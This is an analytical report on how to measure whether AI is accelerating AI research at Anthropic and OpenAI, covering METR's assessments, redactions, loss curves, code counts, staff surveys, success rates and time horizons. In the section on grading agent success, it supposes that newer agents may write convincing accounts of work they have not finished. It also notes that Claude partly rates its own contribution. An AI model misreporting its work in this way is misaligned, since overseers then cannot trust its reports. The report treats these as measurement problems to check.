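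The confidence interval covers only statistical error for one method of analysis. Under other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration would be an artifact.

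METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

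Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could still disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Readers can roughly reproduce the 1.9 figure, but they cannot verify the 80 percent.

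### The August risk report

METR used the same access to check a claim Anthropic had already made. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). The private version was more equivocal, with a central estimate just below a factor of two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still wrote that it was plausible "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

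METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

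The disagreement between 1.97 and "just below two" has no practical significance. But with a threshold at exactly two, a difference far smaller than the measurement error determines whether the result passes, and Anthropic reported that it did not.

In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated R&D. METR criticized the staff survey on which the report partly relied for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research.

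### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, based on METR's findings, the threshold "has already been crossed." Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

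Cotra argues that the pace of progress has roughly doubled and that AI is plausibly the main reason. The policy also lets Anthropic act on a rate it expects but has not yet observed. With a central estimate of about 2x and no obvious bottleneck ahead, it would be odd for the company not to expect a doubled rate.

The policy also compares the current pace with the rate Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI. Suppose the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, and the actual pace is only 1.7 times that. With the same 80 percent share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to pass both tests, which is within METR's range but well above its central estimate. This calculation is rough because it treats a guess as a measurement and assumes that the effects of different causes add up.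 Still, "may imminently meet" is a defensible description of the present, and Cotra's reading is stronger as a forecast.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) disputes how to read METR's AECI graph and redraws it with several trend lines. One fits the data quite well with a jump at Mythos, which succeeded Opus as Anthropic's largest model family, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the new model, raises the ratio to 1.69. dprkay suspects that progress is now about twice as fast as before, as METR says, but that for much of 2026 it was nearer 1.5 times as fast.

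A comment in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) is more skeptical. In 2024, the slope of the best models' scores roughly doubled. This change came almost entirely from OpenAI's models, nostalgebraist writes, and Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Anthropic may only have begun to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did, in which case coding agents may not have contributed much to Anthropic's speedup.

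| Reading | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the main cause of a doubled rate (METR) | The slope keeps rising as the AI improves | Internal scores, dated by when training ended; a log of which advances depended on AI |
| One jump, then a slope 1.63 times as steep (dprkay) | An unusually large model accounts for part of the gain | Size and training compute of each model |
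| Late arrival of reasoning training (nostalgebraist) | The slope settles at its new level, and OpenAI has no second break | Compute spent on reinforcement learning, model by model |

More benchmark scores alone would take a long time to settle the disagreement between METR and dprkay. dprkay puts the slope of the Mythos models at 27 to 29 points a year, against 29 for the overall trend. After another year those lines would be at most two points apart, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. The two readings differ mainly about what happened around the Mythos release, and Anthropic already has the compute records that could show whether that model was unusually large for its date. Publishing these records even as a relative series, with the first model set to 100, would help outsiders a great deal. The third reading is easier for outsiders to test because OpenAI also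 uses agents heavily. If agents were the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI's progress should be accelerating too.

### Pretraining loss as a second yardstick

One measure of AI progress is how well language models predict text. Before a language model learns to follow instructions or solve problems, it is pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

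OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a common measure of progress for the industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces, so progress in prediction is the key to overall progress. Loss is also practical to use, because a company can calculate it for every base model on the same fixed text, without graders or a set of exam questions that could run out.

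OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on part of its own codebase held out of training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and recent models have gone below 0.8, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

METR fitted two connected lines to these figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts the break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the newest internal model. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten.

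Part of the sevenfold ratio comes from a weak baseline. Between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, log-perplexity fell by 0.08, which would have taken nearly four years at the supposed earlier rate. The first line therefore averages a fast start with a long plateau. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI was catching up when the slope steepened. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended the plateau around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim that this explanation is definitely true, only that it is the hypothesis to beat.

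Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where Jared Kaplan is chief science officer, and published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not register reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Figures from the reply, collected in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), make the point with OpenAI's own models:

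| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points below o3. Anyone tracking only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, the largest acceleration recorded by then. Kaplan adds that a company can change its loss by altering the training mix or the test format, and that a limit on loss could push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

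Loss can also fall without a matching break in capability indexes. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed one when OpenAI's loss began to plunge in 2026. METR researchers hypothesize that this happens because models differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem. Gains in that skill could raise benchmark scores while loss stays the same, or mask the effect when loss falls.

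Only the slopes of the companies' loss curves can be compared, not the levels, because each company measures loss on its own private code. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had never flattened out. So Anthropic shows a clear break in its index and a faint one in its loss, while OpenAI shows a clear break in its loss and no new one in the index. If AI assistance were speeding up every part of research at both companies, all four series should bend. The uneven pattern is what we would expect if company-specific events explained much of what the charts show. AI could still be contributing a lot, by helping one company with pretraining and the other with reinforcement learning.

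### Attributing the acceleration

We can detect acceleration from dates and scores, but attributing it to AI also requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI, because three other causes could produce the same change in the trend.

The first rival explanation is faster growth in compute. METR was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up, and it had seen the internal figures, so this is the best-supported part of its attribution. But that finding is about the trend, and one model could still have used an unusually large share of the company's chips, a possibility dprkay raises about Mythos. A company can also give its researchers more computing power for experiments without enlarging its final training runs.

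Headcount is harder to dismiss. By dprkay's count, METR quotes 11 researchers. Two of them mentioned hiring; one ranked it first among the causes, and the other put it in the top two. Anthropic redacted a third researcher's favored explanation, leaving only the label "non-AI factor." Eleven quotations can't show how common each view is, and METR itself had criticized Anthropic's staff survey as weak evidence, but the people closest to the work evidently did not all give the same answer.

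The third rival explanation for a faster pace is a one-time advance, such as reasoning training, which doubled the pace in 2024 with little help from AI. The effects of such an advance should fade once the company has exploited it, while the effects of AI assistance should grow with each better model. A slope that keeps steepening would therefore be the strongest evidence for AI assistance, but Anthropic's series since October 2025 is too short to show one.

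Subtracting the growth in compute from total progress gives only an uncertain estimate of how much better software contributed, because the calculation rests on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of these assumptions could change estimates of software progress by close to an order of magnitude. The software contribution would also still have to be divided between people and AI. Cotra instead infers that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger boost to researchers' labor, and finds that staff reports roughly agree. That agreement is some support, though it draws on the same kind of self-report that METR distrusted in February's survey.

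### How accurate the reference is

There is good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up. METR's confidence interval for the AECI lies entirely above 1, and even the least favorable of METR's alternative analyses gave 1.1. The size of the speedup is much less certain, and the estimate of how much of it is due to AI is a judgment by well-informed people whose reasons Anthropic has withheld.

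Random errors in measuring the pace of progress limit how closely any indicator can correlate with the measurements. The observed correlation equals the indicator's correlation with the true pace multiplied by the square root of the measurement's reliability, which is the share of its variation that reflects real differences. If half of the variation in measured pace is noise, an indicator that follows the true pace perfectly will show a correlation of only about 0.71 and look mediocre.

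An indicator will seem more accurate than it is if it shares errors with the reference used to validate it. For example, if a company checks its benchmark index against its agents' performance on similar tasks, training aimed at those tasks will raise both scores. A reference that uses different material, such as loss on private code, gives some protection, though that loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning.

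The width of METR's interval for the AECI is the main limit on checking a trigger set at double the old rate of progress. Suppose one indicator implies that Anthropic is progressing 1.6 times as fast as before and another implies 2.5 times. Only the second would put the company over its threshold, but both figures fall inside the interval, so the best outside measurement of AI progress so far cannot show which indicator is wrong.

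## Checking what each indicator really measures

In medicine, a laboratory has to show that its test measures cholesterol before anyone can ask whether cholesterol predicts heart attacks. The same blood should give the same result on another day or another machine, and other substances should not register as cholesterol. This step is called analytical validation. AI companies' indicators need it too, because most are new and the companies define the terms themselves. For each indicator, a checker needs to find out what the company counts, what it leaves out, what it divides the count by and who does the counting.

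### Lines of code

Line count is among the most repeatable indicators, because two people who run the same script on the same codebase will get the same number. Choosing a baseline is harder. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but its introduction uses 2021–2025 as the baseline. Output per engineer was flat through 2024 and began to rise in 2025, so including 2025 should raise the baseline and lower the multiple. METR describes the same figure as Mythos increasing merged code eightfold, which attributes to one model a rise that began before it existed.

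Anthropic gave a much larger figure for the third quarter in a securities filing, with daily code contributed per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level (Infobae, October 2026). This figure and the earlier one may not count the same thing. Anthropic distinguishes lines merged into production from a broader total that includes scripts and experimental code, and a switch from one measure to the other could explain part of the difference. If both figures do count the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, while METR's central estimate was that the pace of progress had doubled since 2025.

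Another problem is that code not attributed to Claude was not necessarily written by a person. In May, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the merged code. If engineers were merging eight times as much as in 2024, the remaining 20 percent would be 1.6 times everything they merged in 2024, when AI wrote very little. It is unlikely that engineers who had handed most of their coding to Claude were also writing more code themselves than before. Anthropic's explanation is that its system for attributing code has gaps and that the remainder includes automatically generated files.

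The company warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain," because it measures quantity rather than quality. A contributor to the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. If people kept writing as many lines as before, a 90 percent AI share would mean ten times as much code, but AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. The next section covers the separate question of how much research a given amount of code yields.

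### Agent running time

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so the indicator measures running time rather than work done, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported it as agents doing three days' work for every day that human researchers do. An agent that spends eight hours failing to solve a problem adds a full workday, while one that solves it in ten minutes adds about a fiftieth of a day. A faster model could therefore speed up research and lower the indicator.

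The denominator is also broader than the word "researcher" suggests, since OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Its usage data cover most but not all agent activity, because the tools change so quickly.

OpenAI's later report put the average at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Such an average can depend heavily on a few people. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, while researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that those amounts had risen by 62 and 105 percent, respectively, in a month. OpenAI said the increase could reflect a move to more expensive models or changes in how the agents behave, as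 well as more activity. Holding prices fixed would remove the effect of moving to more expensive models.

OpenAI did a better check on a more modest indicator, the number of posts in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. The number fell during 2026, which fits reports that agents are good at troubleshooting. The company looked into whether the questions had moved to another channel run by people, and to its knowledge they had not. Its count of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but it noted that its computing power had grown too, so agents might not be the reason.

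### Staff surveys

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic sensibly asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which excludes extra work that nobody would have done without AI. The company still expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR's experiments with software developers, covered in a later section, show that people can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

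Survey results also depend on who answers. For an earlier survey of 132 engineers and researchers, Anthropic recruited through internal channels and by approaching people directly. If keen users of Claude were more likely to reply, the median would be too high even if everyone answered accurately.

OpenAI asked 101 people a different question. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, then 60 people with agents produce about as much as 100 without them, so the agents multiply output by about 1.7. This conversion is rough because people may want to keep colleagues for reasons other than output. The two surveys were also done at different companies and in different months. But the later survey gave a much lower number even though the agents were presumably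 better by then, so the wording of the question probably explains much of the difference.

### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. This estimate appears to measure automation directly. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. This matches level 4 of the scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective."

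A single cutoff can make gradual change look sudden. Suppose tasks amounting to a quarter of a company's research are just below level 4. A small improvement could then raise the AI-led share from zero to 25 percent. Before that, AI could improve from level 1 to level 3 on every task without changing the share. If Anthropic published the share of work at each level, readers could tell whether automation had advanced broadly or one cluster of tasks had reached level 4.

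The result also depends on how tasks are weighted. Anthropic weights them by human working time, which could mean the time people now spend or the time they would have spent without AI. At a hypothetical company, staff would spend 60 hours a week on coding and 40 on planning without AI. AI now leads the coding, which people spend five hours supervising, and planning still takes them 40 hours. AI leads 60 percent of the work if the company weights tasks by the hours they would take without AI, but only 11 percent (5 of 45 hours) if it weights them by the hours people spend now.

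Neither choice handles work that would not have been done without AI. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the supervising engineer estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Anthropic was never going to assign someone to it for four years, so counting all that time would exaggerate how much of the company's previous research AI had taken over. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to using either the fraction of work done by AI or the acceleration of current work as a measure, because having AI changes what work a company does.

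The ratings come partly from Claude, so the system that Anthropic is assessing helps grade its own contribution. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organizations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor these figures. The evaluators could start by having people rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

### How a company decides that an agent succeeded

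In OpenAI's November report, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. These rates are a closer measure of research output than running time is, but they depend on several judgments about each task.

OpenAI groups tasks by how long a person would have taken, but it estimates these times instead of measuring them, and errors can affect the trend. If the estimates drift upward, some 90-minute tasks will move into the two-to-four-hour group. They are easier than most tasks in that group, so its success rate rises. They were also harder than most tasks in the group they left, so its rate may rise too. Cancer doctors call the equivalent problem stage migration. Better scans move some patients into a more advanced stage, and survival rates improve in both stages even if no one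 lives longer.

Another judgment is whether the agent succeeded. For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier," an AI grader that looks for evidence of how each task turned out, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a grader could settle only 80 of 100 tasks and found that 37 of them succeeded, the company would report a 46 percent success rate, but the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 37 to 57 percent. The true rate may be nearer the lower end, because tasks that are hard to grade are often open-ended, and AI tends to do worse on those.

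The grader also makes mistakes on the tasks it does settle. If it recognizes a share *h* of real successes and wrongly passes a share *f* of failures, then

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

Suppose *h* is 90 percent and *f* is 15 percent. A measured 46 percent then corresponds to a true rate of about 41 percent, and a measured 23 percent to about 11 percent. If these error rates stayed constant, the true improvement was therefore larger than the measured one. For grading errors to account for the whole increase, *f* would have to rise from 15 to about 41 percent. *f* may have risen somewhat, since newer agents may write more convincing accounts of work they have not finished, but a rise that large seems unlikely. A company can check by having people regrade a sample of sessions from both periods.

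In one of two published checks on AI graders, Anthropic compared a classifier of coding sessions with automatic records. More than 90 percent of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes, so the classifier rarely applied that label wrongly. The check does not measure how many coding sessions the classifier missed. It is also much easier to determine whether code changed than whether a task succeeded.

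The other check concerned research judgment. Anthropic chose 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Reassuringly, the grader did not always favor AI, but the two results also show how much a success rate depends on which cases a company selects.

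Human help also complicates the count. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The November figures count only success without intervention and use an updated method, so the two series are not comparable. The number of interventions also depends on how closely people watch the agents. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers now run at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and someone supervising four agents may step in less often than someone supervising one. If so, some tasks that once counted as assisted would now count as unaided, even though the agents were no better.

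### When the mix of tasks changes

An overall success rate can rise without agents getting better at anything. Take OpenAI's success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing code to serve models. Suppose those two rates stay fixed, and researchers give agents only these two kinds of work, in proportions invented for this example:

| | Monitoring | Serving code | Overall success |
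|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier month | 30% of tasks | 70% of tasks | 0.30 × 79 + 0.70 × 25 = 41% |
| Later month | 60% of tasks | 40% of tasks | 0.60 × 79 + 0.40 × 25 = 57% |

The total rises by 16 points because researchers delegated more of the work that agents already did well. That may be useful to the company, but it is not an improvement in the agents.

When both the mix of tasks and the success rates change, an analyst can separate their effects. Suppose success on serving code also rises from 25 to 35 percent, which brings the later total to 61 percent. Serving code made up 55 percent of tasks on average over the two months, so the 10-point improvement contributes 5.5 points of the 20.2-point increase. The shift toward monitoring contributes the other 14.7 points.

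OpenAI acknowledged that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so part of the rise from 23 to 46 percent could come from a different mix of tasks. With success rates as far apart as 79 and 25 percent, a 23-point rise from this cause alone would require 43 percent of all tasks to move from the harder kind to the easier one, a big shift in seven months. The change in mix could also have hidden some improvement. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks, and if the tasks within each group also became harder, the agents improved by more than the figures show. OpenAI could largely resolve this by publishing success rates for each kind of task, along with a total that keeps March's mix.

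A more direct remedy is to give everyone the same task. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave people eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, randomly assigning them to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The mix of tasks cannot explain this result, because there was only one task. But the study was a pilot, and because it compared two AI models, it does not show how much either one helps compared with no AI. Few research tasks have such a clear score, either.

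Anthropic runs a similar test without people at each model release. It asks Claude to speed up code that trains a small model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code was and should not be read as a speedup of real training. The comparison between models is still informative because every model starts from the same code.

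### Time horizons on benchmarks and at work

METR's time horizon also rests on a common set of tasks, and METR timed people on many of them. One task was to speed up a Python tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips, which took hired programmers about eight hours, according to Understanding AI. The measure is weakest for long tasks. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's suite had few of them and that the human completion times for these were more often guesses. Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

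The tasks are also cleaner than real work. Epoch AI points out that fine-tuning a small model is very different from coordinating five projects in a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. In November, METR added longer, more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful.

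In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between AI performance on benchmarks and at work. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into estimated METR time horizons at 80 percent success, then compared these with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models as of September 1, Naam's conversion gave 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI's internal horizon, which works out to about 12 minutes.

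We can roughly check that surprisingly low number against OpenAI's published success rates. A logistic curve through the 46 and 35 percent rates, placed at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, reaches 80 percent at around 16 minutes. This estimate is imprecise because it extrapolates far below two hours, but Naam's figure is of the right order of magnitude. The internal horizon is short because the success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, so agents must also be failing many short tasks.

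Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that some workplace tasks are impossible. If 20 percent of the tasks people delegate were impossible, even a perfect agent could not succeed on more than 80 percent, however long the tasks were. But this probably cannot explain the whole gap. If 30 percent of OpenAI's tasks in both groups were impossible, dividing the success rates by 0.7 and refitting the curve would lengthen the horizon nearly fivefold, to about 77 minutes, which still leaves a gap of about sevenfold.

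The objection that the ECI might not be the ideal measure is stronger. Naam's benchmark horizons are converted from another index, so they have conversion error on top of METR's own uncertainty about long tasks. OpenAI's unaided success rate could also make the workplace horizon too short, since it leaves out tasks in which someone helped an agent that might have finished anyway.

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam had little Anthropic data because the company has not published the same detail. Anthropic does report that Claude succeeded in 76 percent of its most open-ended coding sessions in May, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. However, a Claude grader judged which sessions succeeded, and Anthropic sorted them by type rather than by how long the work would take a person. Anthropic could answer the objection directly by publishing success rates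 by task length, as OpenAI did.

Naam argues persuasively that a benchmark horizon of a day does not mean an agent can handle a day's research unsupervised. But the benchmark could still be a useful indicator of acceleration, just as a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high still shows whether the weather is warming. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. This is a stronger objection, but the comparison covers only a few months, during which the mix of tasks may have changed.

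### Comparing people and agents by cost

METR has proposed an alternative to the time horizon called the expenditure horizon. On a problem with a numerical score, people and agents improve the score as they spend more on labor, AI use and experiments. Agents currently tend to do better on small budgets and people on large ones. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two achieve the same improvement. It uses the whole score instead of a pass or fail, and it includes computing costs, which the time horizon leaves out.

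METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each further 1 percent improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor. METR then spent more than $10,000 on six agent runs, which started from a model that trained in about 86 seconds. The runs' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. A person would need about $3,000 of labor to make training 1.2 percent faster.

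METR also found a measurement fault that could affect many AI research benchmarks. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that keeps its best result from many attempts will appear to improve even if it has discovered nothing. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their final programs were no faster than the starting one when METR reran them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70 percent of the best models' contributions.

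The method works only for problems with a clear score and fairly steady progress, and it doesn't measure people and agents working together, which is how companies do most of their research. It would also stop working when it mattered most, because if agents became more cost-effective than people at every budget, the two curves would never cross and there would be no horizon to report.

### Which checks to run

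Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking AI R&D automation, grouped into experiments, staff surveys, records of daily operations, and facts about the organization such as headcount. They recommend using several together because each has different weaknesses. Compute's share of R&D spending, for example, is easy to calculate from accounts and depends little on staff's memory, but it also rises when chips become more expensive. Automatic time tracking would show how researchers spend their days, but it raises privacy concerns and companies would have to build the software.

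The reliability ratings below are judgments about whether a second honest count would give the same number, not about how well the indicator tracks progress. The checks assume that the company is trying to measure accurately. People who know that a number has consequences may game it, which a later section covers.

| Indicator | Reliability | Main distortion | Check to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code per engineer | High | Counts low-value code; the baseline or type of code may change | Track defects in AI-written code, grouped by how closely people reviewed it |
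| Agent running time | High | Counts wasted effort; faster agents can lower it | Trace a random sample of runs to results that someone used |
| Spending on agents | High | Price changes; a few heavy users | Hold prices fixed; report how compute is split among research activities |
| Staff estimates of speedup | Low | Overestimation, question wording, who replies | Compare with automatic time tracking and with experiments |
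| Share of research led by AI | Low to medium | One cutoff, unclear weights, AI rating its own work | Publish the share at every level; have people rate a blind sample |
| Unaided task success | Medium | Changing mix, grader errors, uncertain cases | Fix the mix; regrade old and new sessions; report the uncertain share |
| Time horizon | High for short tasks, low for long ones | Tidy tasks, guessed human times | Compare with success at work on tasks of the same length |
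| Expenditure horizon | Medium | Chance improvements, reliance on one problem | Rerun final results; add problems and human–AI teams |
| Compute's share of R&D spending | High | Chip prices, larger training runs | Separate agents' use of compute from training |

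## Tracing the path from code to progress

Even a flawless count of merged code would not show how much faster AI is progressing. Estimating that requires explaining how extra code leads to better models and putting a number on each step. Such an explanation can be plausible and still wrong, as the doctors' was in CAST. But once the steps and their numbers are written down, people can check them one at a time and see which assumptions matter most.

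More code raises researchers' output, and higher output brings better models sooner. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's effective output with computing power held fixed. R&D speedup is the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of progress. An uplift of 3 means AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything three times as fast, including thinking and talking to colleagues. That is worth more than tripling the staff, since three people rarely get three times as much done as one.

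### From code to researcher uplift

In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code would imply about uplift. Kwa used a production function, which is an economist's formula for how much output comes from given amounts of several inputs. Here the inputs are code and everything else a researcher contributes, such as ideas, experimental plans and written results. The most common version is the Cobb-Douglas function:

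*Y* = *L*^β × *W*^(1−β).

*Y* is research output, *L* is the amount of code, *W* is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If AI multiplies the code by *M* and leaves other work unchanged, the uplift is *M*^β. Kwa set β at one half, roughly the median of what colleagues considered reasonable. Eight times as much code then gives an uplift of √8, or 2.83.

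In this formula, each doubling of code raises research output by about 40 percent, however much code there already is. That may be wrong. Code and other work could be complements, like left and right shoes, so that more code is of little use without more ideas to go with it. They could also be substitutes, like butter and margarine. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function covers both cases:

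*Y* = [β × *L*^ρ + (1 − β) × *W*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. Values below 1 mean complements, values above 1 mean substitutes, and a value of exactly 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas function again. Let *g* be the factor by which AI raises the code produced per hour of coding. If researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, then

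*U* = [β × *g*^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1)) and *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1),

where *U* is the uplift. Nobody outside Anthropic knows *g* or σ, but the company has published *M*, and at *M* = 8 that turns out to be nearly enough.

If σ is 0.5, extra code is worth little by itself, so researchers with good coding agents cut coding to 17 percent of their time and spend the rest on other work. To merge eight times as much code in that time, they must code about 23 times as fast, and the uplift is 2.75. If σ is 2, code can replace much of the other work, so researchers spend 83 percent of their time coding and need to code only 4.8 times as fast to merge eight times as much. The uplift is then 2.91, almost the same as before, even though researchers divide their time very differently.

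The eightfold figure also rules out the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which every line of code needs a fixed amount of other work. In that case, even instant coding would free only half of each researcher's time, so the other work, and therefore the amount of code, could at most double.

The estimate is much more sensitive to β. The Cobb-Douglas uplift is 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30 percent of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70 percent. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this share. Anthropic could reduce that uncertainty with little effort by asking long-serving staff or looking through old calendars, which would improve the whole calculation.

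### Wordy code and code of little use

These calculations treat a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line in 2024, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. The only direct evidence Kwa cites is thin. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten open-source developers did some tasks with AI and some without, and added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.22 to 2.57, and the models they used are now obsolete. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which implies an uplift of about 2.1.

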